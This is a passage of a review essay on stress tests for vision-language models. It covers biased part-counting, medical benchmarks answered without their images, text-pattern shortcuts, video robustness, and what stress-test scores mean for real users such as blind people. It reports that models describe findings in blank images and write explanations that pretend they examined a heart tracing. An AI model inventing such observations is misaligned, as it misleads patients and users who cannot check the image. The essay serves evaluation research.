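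As with ImageNet-A, the designers selected hard items, so the scores don't estimate error rates in ordinary use. The selection may also lower the scores of assistants that use CLIP as their image network, such as LLaVA-1.5, if the penalty that Phang and colleagues found for language models also applies to these assistants.

### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered images of well-known objects and asked five models released that year to count the objects' parts. For example, they added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and removed a piece from the starting position of a chessboard. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every counting and identification question correctly on the unaltered images.

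For the animal test, an image generator added one leg to each of 91 animals, which produced three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. The researchers inspected the images and threw out unclear ones. They asked the models, in neutral wording, how many legs each animal had. GPT-4.1 was right 9.5% of the time, and the other four models were each right less than 1% of the time.

Miscounting alone can't explain this. Vo and colleagues also recorded the bias rate, the share of answers that would have been correct for the normal object. Across all seven kinds of image, the models answered 17% of the questions correctly and gave the normal object's answer 76% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether an altered image showed an animal with four legs, they were right 25% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

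The 17% average slightly overstates the models' performance. One of the seven kinds consists of optical illusions with yes-or-no questions, on which the models scored 51%, about what guessing would give. Their average on the other six is 11%. People's accuracy under a time limit ranged from about 45% to 96%, so some of the images are also difficult for people in a hurry.

Jacobsen and colleagues called this error excessive invariance. It also meets the strictest condition for calling a failure hidden, since a clean score of 100% showed no sign of it. The clean score missed the error because an assistant that recognises a dog and answers "four" without counting its legs is nearly always right on ordinary photos.

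Two further experiments suggest where the models lose the information. A simple classifier trained on the internal values of image networks got the leg counts right 95% of the time, so the networks had encoded the extra leg, at least in the models the researchers could inspect. Removing the background from the images raised the assistants' average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the bias rate from 76% to 35%. Apparently the more easily a model recognises the object, the less its answer depends on the details. Telling the models to check their answers or rely only on the image made little difference. Two models trained specifically to count, Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36%.

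Accuracy was also low on images that people are more likely to show an assistant than a five-legged dog. It was 6% on altered logos and 26% on incomplete chess positions.

### Medical questions without their images

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, Microsoft Research, September 2025) reports the broadest set of such tests in medicine. It covers six models and six medical benchmarks, but the tests that removed or changed the input in a controlled way used only two of the benchmarks, one from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and one from *JAMA*. Both consist of multiple-choice questions about a case, with one or more medical images. The table shows accuracy in percent with and without the images.

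| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, scored only 33% and 38% with the images. On the NEJM questions, GPT-5 did slightly better without the images than GPT-4o did with them.

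Removing the images barely changed the models' ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from second to fourth on JAMA and dropped behind o4-mini on NEJM, and the other models kept their order. The leaderboard was therefore a fair guide to which models would answer more questions correctly, but it didn't reliably show how well they read medical images. The small drops in accuracy on JAMA don't show that a model is at fault, because clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text, and a doctor would use the case description too.

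A stricter test used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. Many consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and five options, so guessing should give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images. Without them, GPT-5 and o3 each scored 37.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.1%, and o4-mini scored 33.7%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without them because it usually declined to answer.

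Declining was the correct response, but the scoring counted it as an error. The prompt also told the models to reply only with one of the options, so a model that guessed was following instructions. GPT-4o had the lowest score in the test, 3.4%, but arguably behaved best. It is no great surprise that the other models guessed, but they were right surprisingly often, with scores well above 20%.

In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues ran a smaller test with 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors. They chose questions that required interpreting an image, then replaced each image with a blank one.

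| Model | Accuracy with image | Accuracy with blank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% |

Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's large drop as a sign that it depends most on the images, but they also attribute much of the drop to refusals. A model that refuses to answer when an image is missing doesn't necessarily read images better when they are present. The scores have margins of error of about 7 to 11 points, so the differences between the other three models mean little. It is safer to conclude that the questions needed their images less than was assumed when they were selected, or that the questions were already in the models' training data.

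The explanations are more troubling than the scores. Felizzi and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, and all four models sometimes described findings in a blank image. In one case, GPT-5-mini was given a blank image instead of a heart tracing. It reported a slow heartbeat, with the upper chambers beating faster than the lower ones, and gave the correct diagnosis. The answer counts as a success, but anyone reading the explanation would think the model had examined a tracing. Gu and colleagues found similar invented findings when they checked explanations by hand.

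### Shuffled options and swapped images

Gu and colleagues also shuffled the answer options for the 175 questions. With the images, accuracy rose by about 5 points for GPT-5, fell by 3 for o4-mini and rose by 3 or less for the rest. Without the images, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 lost 4 to 6 points, and o4-mini's score stayed the same.

The abstract describes this as models changing their answers "under trivial prompt changes", but the figures don't support that claim. With 175 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points. Accuracy also doesn't measure changed answers, because a model could switch 20 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right and keep the same score. Counting the switches would show how often models change their answers.

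Replacing the wrong options with ones from unrelated questions had a much larger effect. With the images, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9% once all four wrong options were irrelevant, as expected when the alternatives are easier. Without the images, its accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the level of guessing. The question text was the same, so the earlier above-chance accuracy must have come from the original options. Perhaps the models had seen the published quiz, or had learned which of several similar conditions tends to be the answer.

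In another version, Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which let the models decline to answer. Accuracy without the images rose for four of the five models, since few used that option, and fell slightly for o3. The scoring is inconsistent because the paper's worked examples mark "Unknown" as the right answer when the image is missing, but the accuracy figures are still based on the original diagnosis. A model that sensibly chose "Unknown" would therefore have lost points.

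The closest parallel to the altered animals is a 40-question test in which Gu and colleagues replaced each image with one that matched an originally wrong option, making that option correct. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% for GPT-5, from 80.8% to 47.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 76.7% to 52.5% for o3, and from 71.7% to 37.5% for o4-mini. It rose from 36.7% to 41.7% for GPT-4o.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned links between images and answers. But the drop alone doesn't show that the models kept choosing the old diagnosis, and the paper has no equivalent of the bias rate. In one of its examples, all five models answered Paget disease for an image of a cerebral aneurysm, which was neither the old answer nor the new one. The replacement images came from a web search and may have been harder, as the researchers acknowledge. GPT-5's 51.7% is also far above chance, so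 it must often have used the new image.

Gu and colleagues combined the five tests into an overall robustness score between 0 and 1. Applying their formula to the reported results gives GPT-4o about 0.95 and the other four models between 0.82 and 0.85. By this measure, GPT-4o is the most robust by a wide margin, although it had the lowest exam scores of the five models.

Much of this reversal comes from the formula. GPT-4o started the image-swap test at 36.7%, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The formula also counts the improvement with easier options as fragility. It penalises a model both for losing accuracy when images are removed from the full benchmarks and for keeping accuracy when they are removed from the 175 questions. The separate results are more useful than this ranking.

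Gu and colleagues found a more convincing reversal in model rankings without using misleading inputs. They had the models write reports on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a hospital dataset. GPT-5, which led GPT-4o by 14 points on the NEJM questions, scored slightly below it on all five measures of report quality. MedVERSA, a model built for radiology, scored well above both.

### Where correct answers without the image come from

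A model can score highly without images because it learned relevant facts before the test, or because the test's wording and answers follow patterns that a model can learn. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure such patterns.

They split a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, on the questions and answers in four of them, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had been used as the test. The model never received an image and never trained on the questions it was tested on, so any gain over the same model before training comes from patterns that run through the whole benchmark.

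| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and objects in video) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require images) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video questions) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (college-level subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, and their answers follow easily visible patterns. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that include one.

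MMMU has almost nothing of this kind to learn, yet GPT-4o answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that this success mostly reflects knowledge from GPT-4o's original training. (The gain on MMMU depends somewhat on the measure. It is 5.4 points if one counts top answers instead of averaging the probability of the right one.)

Patterns in the text can make training look more successful than it was. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so the model could have made most of the gain without learning anything about video. They then used hand-written rules to remove the 54% of benchmark questions that were easiest to answer from text patterns. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7%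 to 32.0% without video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it, so the gap between the two scores widened. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap unchanged on average.

Neither medical study included an audit like this. Such an audit could show whether the NEJM options follow a learnable pattern, but it couldn't separate medical knowledge from memory of published questions, because a model acquires both before the test. The difference matters because only medical knowledge would help a model infer a diagnosis from a patient's history in a clinic.

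*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Ok, Kang and Lee, 2026) filtered 386,324 questions from 43 benchmarks. It removed those that at least two thirds of the models tested without images answered correctly, and those that every model answered correctly in the normal test. Together, the two filters removed 30% of the questions.

### Video tests with a floor and a ceiling

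A score on a misleading test is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would achieve and how well people do. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) reports both where possible. Its benchmark, REVEAL, has five groups of tests for models that answer questions about video. The table shows some results in percent for three of the 12 models, all released in 2025.

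| Task | Chance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the camera's movement | 16.7 | 24.3 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 98 |
| Reject a false claim from a supposed expert | 50.0 | 78.9 | 48.1 | 38.6 | 89.6 |
| Follow cooking steps shown in an unusual order | – | 69.1 | 24.5 | 16.0 | 94.9 |
| Choose the option to abstain for a blank video | – | 9.3 | 56.8 | 14.9 | 100 |
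| Notice inserted objects, colour shifts or noise | – | 91.3 | 78.8 | 56.2 | 93 |
| Notice shuffled, mixed or missing footage | – | 30.6 | 9.3 | 2.8 | 97 |

The chance level affects how to interpret some scores. Qwen scored 38.6% on false claims, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it must lean towards agreeing with them. But the score counts only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would get 100%. Adding true claims would make the test fairer.

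Sethuraman and colleagues go too far when they also treat scores below chance on camera movement as a sign of bias. This part of REVEAL has at most 500 questions, so GPT-5-nano's 13.7% is within random error of the 16.7% expected by chance. The gap between models and people is clear, even though the human figures come from five annotators and as few as 25 items per task.

The blank-video test handles missing input better than the medical tests do because it lets models abstain and counts abstaining as correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 9% of ten-second blanks and only 1% of 45-second ones. Otherwise, it usually gave the answer that would fit a typical recipe.

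In another test, the researchers split each frame into four partly masked copies, so that viewers had to combine several frames to see the scene. People still correctly answered 97% of the questions they had got right on the original videos, but Gemini's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%. Here, too, the models could answer that the video didn't contain enough information, and that counted as an error. It is an error, since people can solve the task, but it is much less harmful than inventing a scene, and the reported accuracy doesn't separate the two.

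Sethuraman and colleagues examined the internals of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to find out why it failed. A simple classifier trained on its image network's values identified camera movement only 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The image network had captured little information about movement, whereas image networks did register the extra legs in the altered animals. Better prompting or fine-tuning of the language part might help with the legs, but it can't recover movement that the image network never captured.

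### Which failures shrink in newer models

The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025, so these scores include no models from 2026. The best NaturalBench group score rose by 15 points between GPT-4o and o3, which was released less than a year after the tested version of GPT-4o. Scores from 2025 may therefore be poor predictors of current assistants' scores. The direction of change among the tested models is a better guide to what might persist.

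Models have become better at reading images. On the 175 medical questions that require an image, GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o when the image was present. Larger models also detected more of the visible oddities in videos. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL detected 19% of them, and the 72-billion-parameter version detected 56%.

The same increase in size did not improve detection of out-of-order events, which stayed at about 3%. Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok-4, released after their five main models, also did similarly poorly on altered objects. In the Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral families, the larger models tended to do worse than the smaller ones and gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often. This may be partly because larger models have a stronger memory of how things usually look.

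Newer models are not consistently more or less likely than older ones to decline to answer. In the medical tests, GPT-4o, the oldest of the main models, refused most often when the image was missing, while the newer ones usually guessed. But GPT-5-nano abstained on more than half of the blank videos when abstaining was a listed option. A fair retest of newer assistants would have to offer that option and count it as correct whenever the image is missing.

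## What links a stress-test score to failures in use

A weakness that researchers find in a model with a stress test leads to failures in a product only if the product runs the model much as the test did and its users come across similar misleading inputs. The error must also get past any later checks, including the user's own, and matter to someone. The stress test estimates only how often the model fails once it receives a misleading input.

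How a product prompts a model can matter as much as the inputs do. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 87% on ordinary data and 75% on the easier of two out-of-distribution sets, which differ from typical training data. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its score on the ordinary data to 71%, a bigger drop than the change of data had caused. The same instruction raised a Gemini model's score on the harder set from 57% to 69%. A test score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will perform in a product that prompts it differently.

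Errors also differ in how much they matter. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) studied how blind people use Be My AI, an app that describes photos. One participant reported that the app had overestimated her daughter's age by a year. Few people would mind that error, but a benchmark could count it the same as misreading the dose on a medicine label, which could be dangerous.

### How rare failures affect the average

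Let $p$ be the share of queries that meet a misleading candidate, $e_c$ the error rate on ordinary queries and $e_s$ the error rate on misleading ones. The overall error rate is

$$e(p)=(1-p)\,e_c+p\,e_s=e_c+p\,(e_s-e_c)$$

BLIP ViT-B got 18.1% of image queries wrong in the ordinary COCO test and 51.6% wrong after Park and colleagues added RoCOCO's random-word captions. If $p$ is the percentage of queries in use that face such captions, and the rest are like those in the ordinary test, each percentage point of $p$ adds about a third of a point to the overall error rate.

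| Share of queries that meet a misleading candidate | Overall error | Extra failures per million searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.1% | 0 |
| 1% | 18.4% | 3,350 |
| 10% | 21.5% | 33,500 |
| 50% | 34.9% | 167,500 |
| 100% | 51.6% | 335,000 |

At 1%, the overall error rises by less than the margin of error of a test with 5,000 queries, so a company that tracked only the average would probably miss the increase. But the extra failures may all affect the same people. If the misleading candidates appeared only in searches for medicines, and these made up 1% of all searches, people looking for medicines would get a wrong first result 52% of the time while the company reported an overall error rate of 18.4%. The company would see the problem if it measured error rates separately for different kinds of query.

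The 51.6% is probably too high for an ordinary collection, because every caption in RoCOCO's pool has an altered copy. A collection with one near-miss per photo would cause fewer errors. But some of BLIP's 18.1% starting error consists of correct matches that weren't labelled, so the true figure is lower and the extra failures would be a larger share of the total.

The formula also shows when a stress test should change the choice of model. The strongest VSE∞ had a lower error rate than VSRN on the clean test (33.9% against 47.3%) but a higher one on the random-word captions (62.4% against 55.0%). Their overall error rates are equal when $p$ is 64%, so VSRN would be the better choice only if misleading captions affected more than that share of searches. That seems unlikely for a search service that nobody is attacking.

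### Estimating how often inputs mislead

Papers on retrieval often describe a practical use without measuring $p$. *SPARC* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of shoppers who search with partly hidden product photos, but tests its method on COCO and Flickr30k. A standard CLIP model ranked a correct caption first 28% of the time when a quarter of each COCO photo was masked at the centre, and 4% of the time when three quarters was masked. Which figure is closer to a shop's results depends on how much of the product is visible in customers' photos.

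*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) estimates $p$ for a narrower task, yes-or-no questions about whether a photo contains an object. It counts a question as misleading if the object is absent but the scene suggests it. An example is a question about a remote control in a living room that has none. About 2% of questions were misleading in 32 test sets that asked about random objects, compared with 7% in VQAv2, where people wrote the questions about COCO photos. Those people were writing for a dataset, so even the 7% may not match the share among users' questions.

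Which model did best depended on the share of misleading questions. Across 18 models, the ranking by error on random objects was almost unrelated to the ranking by false "yes" answers about objects the scene suggested (Spearman correlation −0.15). Mohammad and Younis therefore predict a model's error from its ordinary error rate, the extra error that a misleading scene causes, and the share of misleading questions in the new setting. This is the formula above, with the extra error measured separately.

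The test for this extra error used photos in which an object had been erased and its surroundings left in place. The model was asked whether the object was there. The extra error is the model's error rate on this question minus its error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same edited photo. The subtraction removes errors caused by the editing or by a habit of answering "yes".

On new photos from two datasets where 80% of the questions were misleading, this method chose models with an average error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for models chosen by ordinary error. It gave no clear improvement on COCO, where misleading questions were also common, although Mohammad and Younis had predicted one. On the random-object sets, where misleading questions were rare, it chose the same model as ordinary error when there were 21 candidates. With 30 candidates, its choices averaged 3.8 points more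 error than the best model, compared with 1.7 points for selection by ordinary error.

Mohammad and Younis tested whether failures on edited photos predict failures on unedited ones. They measured how far a word pasted onto a photo misled each model, then compared this with results on photos of objects that carried real handwritten stickers naming something else. The correlation was 0.76 over 30 models and 0.93 over the nine that they hadn't used to design the method. On another set of photos, collected from the web to provoke false "yes" answers, a model's general tendency to say "yes" predicted its results better than its response to misleading scenes did. The sticker result is good evidence that an edited test can find a weakness that also appears in unedited photos. But the photographers were trying to mislead the models, so the result doesn't show how often users would meet such stickers.

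A company could estimate $p$ from its own logs with an automatic detector, but the estimate would be fragile for rare inputs. If the detector flags a share $q$ of queries, finds a share $s$ of the misleading ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose a detector flags 6% of queries, and it catches 80% of the misleading ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The estimated share of misleading queries is then 1.3%. If the rate of wrong flags were 5.5% instead, the estimate would halve to 0.7%.

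### When someone gains from raising the share

The share of misleading inputs can change quickly once someone profits from them. Zhang and colleagues optimised an image that made up 0.02% of its pool but ranked first for 85% of captions, so counting the misleading items in a collection can badly underestimate how many searches they affect. An attacker can also look for the inputs on which a model does worst, which raises both the number of misleading queries and the error on them, and an estimate from last year's logs would miss both increases.

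A product's own software can have a similar effect without an attacker. If an app resizes every photo in a way that confuses the model, $p$ is 100%.

### When clean accuracy predicts accuracy on new data

A company that doesn't know which difficult inputs its users will send might hope that the model with the best clean score will also do best on those inputs. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) provide the strongest evidence for this in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and tested them both on data like the training data and on data that differed from it. The $R^2$ in the table is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that is explained by a straight-line fit to clean accuracy.

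| Training data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of objects) | A new set collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A new set collected in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet | Photos from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
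| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy usually fell on the new data, but the order of the models stayed much the same. The straight line appears after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues also show mathematically how such a line can arise. In a simplified setting with two classes of data,

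$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transformation, $\alpha$ is the factor by which the distance between the classes changes, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the spread within each class changes. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a model with 95% clean accuracy falls to about 87.5% and one with 90% falls to about 81.5%, so their ranking stays the same.

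The result depends on the data changing in a way unrelated to the models. Miller and colleagues note that the pattern can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the change. RoCOCO, which uses a four-model vote, lies between these cases. But the vote can't fully explain why clean scores poorly predict results on RoCOCO's random-word captions, because its natural-sounding captions come from the same vote and clean scores predict those results well.

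The linear relationship between accuracy on clean data and accuracy on new data also did not hold in some cases without an adversary. In a test on breast-cancer tissue, models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and imaged the tissue. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the relationship negative, so that models with better clean scores do worse on new data.

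### Equal clean scores, unequal weaknesses

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the clean test but behave differently elsewhere. To look for this, they trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers with nearly identical clean scores, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting values.

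The copies averaged 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the original photos did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones. The result was similar for 30 copies of a larger model with extra pretraining, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photos and 1.9 on photos with altered contrast.

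The copies differed much less on ObjectNet, a set of unedited photos of familiar objects in varied settings and positions, than on severely distorted images. The standard deviation across copies on ObjectNet was 0.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for the larger model. These differences were too consistent to be chance, but they would rarely affect someone's choice of model.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested medical models designed for real use. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photos from a new type of camera than on the ordinary test, and the difference was unlikely to be due to the smaller number of new photos. Ten copies of a skin-condition model showed some sign of varying accuracy on one skin type, but D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory. Both tests used stored images, so they show what could happen in a clinic but don't measure how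 the models performed there.

These findings fit with those of Miller and colleagues, who compared models over a wide range of clean accuracy. A model with 90% clean accuracy will usually beat one with 60% on new data too, even if clean accuracy can't separate two models that both score 76%. A stress test adds the most information when clean scores are nearly equal, as they often are when buyers choose between leading products.

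### Tests on recent vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) found the same kind of difference among nine open vision-language models. The researchers distorted the images from 869 questions in 133 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes of resolution. The models scored between 85% and 91% on the original images. Each model lost more than a tenth of its original accuracy, which the paper counts as a severe failure, under 5 to 13 of the distortions.

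| Model | Accuracy on original images | Distortions causing severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 13 |

InternVL3.5-8B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-VL-4B on the original images but had more than twice as many severe failures. Across all nine models, higher scores on the original images still tended to go with fewer severe failures, with a rank correlation of about 0.58 calculated from the paper's results. Model family predicted severe failures better. Every Qwen and Molmo model had between 5 and 7, while every InternVL and Gemma model had between 11 and 13.

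An average over all 133 distortions would hide the worst of these failures. Most mild distortions lowered a model's score by no more than one point, but the most damaging ones, which include artificial enlargement, lowered it by up to 34. How bad an image looked was also a poor predictor of the drop. Severely darkening the photos lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild blur resembling frosted glass lowered them by 8.1. For an app that enlarges every upload, the result for enlargement matters more than the average.

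Saxena and colleagues ran the same distortions on 532 harder questions from MMMU-Pro, where the original scores were between 31% and 42%. A drop of only 3 or 4 points counts as severe on that test, and with so few questions, a drop that small could easily be random error. The severe-failure rates there are therefore weaker evidence.

*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) also compared models with accuracies within one percentage point of each other. Those whose reasoning steps agreed better with the images lost 4% to 7% less on new kinds of data. The analysis's 24 data points come from only eight models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

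### What happens with blind people's photos

Blind and low-vision people rely on image-reading assistants for everyday tasks and often can't check the picture themselves. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly use such tools. About 77% used AI at least weekly to identify products such as food and toiletries. The error they met most often was missing information, such as a brand name or an ingredient.

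The researchers then gave four models 1,859 product photos that blind and low-vision people had taken. The best model identified 98% of the products in photos without quality problems. When a photo was blurred, badly framed or rotated, the best model was GPT-4.1, which identified 75%. It identified 69% when a photo had several of these problems.

These problems are common in real photos. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 46% of 265 photos of medicine packages were legible. If half of someone's photos had quality problems, and the error rate were 2% on good photos and 25% on flawed ones, the formula would give an overall error of about 13.5%, almost all of it from the flawed photos.

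Tests with blurred and rotated images would have predicted lower accuracy on these photos. But Saxena and colleagues tested none of the same models, so we can't check whether the models that did worse on artificial distortions also did worse on blind people's photos. RoCOCO's false captions are a less relevant test for this use because the difficulty is in the photo.

Garg and colleagues ran the models on archived photos. The error rate could be lower in live use, where people can take another photo and some apps give advice on framing. But users can miss errors. Garg and colleagues describe a study in which blind participants detected only half of the mistakes a prototype made with food items, even after repeated attempts. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) notes that blind people often depend entirely on a system's answer because it is hard to verify.

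Half of the survey's respondents also used human interpreters at least weekly to identify products, which gave them another way to catch mistakes. But more than half said they would use only AI when privacy mattered most, so wrong answers about private items may be the least likely to get a second check.

*Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week study in which 20 blind and low-vision people made 553 diary entries about an image-reading app. In a preliminary analysis of 60 entries from six participants, the average trust rating was 3.75 out of 5. Participants trusted the app even for advice on medicine doses. Trust ratings don't show how often the answers were right, but they suggest some users would act on a wrong answer about a dose.

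### A study that would test the link

None of these studies compares a model's stress-test score with its errors in a product. Mohammad and Younis come closest to testing a prediction, but they used benchmark photos. Garg and colleagues used photos from real users but didn't observe what people did with the answers. In medicine, Gu and colleagues warn that benchmark scores don't directly show whether a model is ready for real use, and their stress tests also rely on benchmark questions.

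A diary study would be a good starting point. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), participants used a research app for two weeks, and the researchers encouraged them to submit at least one entry a day. In interviews afterwards, participants could review and discuss their entries. A study of errors could use the same procedure with several models with similar clean scores but different stress-test scores, and publish its predictions before collecting data.

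The app would show each participant an answer from one randomly chosen model. Researchers would later run the other models on the same photo and question. Sighted judges who didn't know which model had answered would decide whether the input was misleading and whether each answer was wrong. Participants would record whether they had noticed a problem and what they did next. Researchers would then have an estimate for each step between a misleading input and harm.

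Measuring how often models fail on misleading inputs in everyday use would require far more data than the 553 entries in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues. If 1% of inputs were misleading, those entries would contain only five or six of them. About 10,000 entries would contain 100, enough to measure an error rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. Researchers could reduce the work by having judges check every entry that a detector flagged and a random sample of the rest, then weighting the results to represent all entries.

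The study would mainly compare models with equal clean scores. If those with worse stress-test scores also made more errors that users failed to notice, the test would help in choosing a model for that product. If they made no more errors than the others, the test might still identify a weakness worth fixing, but the product's users would rarely encounter it. A search company could run a similar study on its own logs, with judges checking the first result for a sample of queries.
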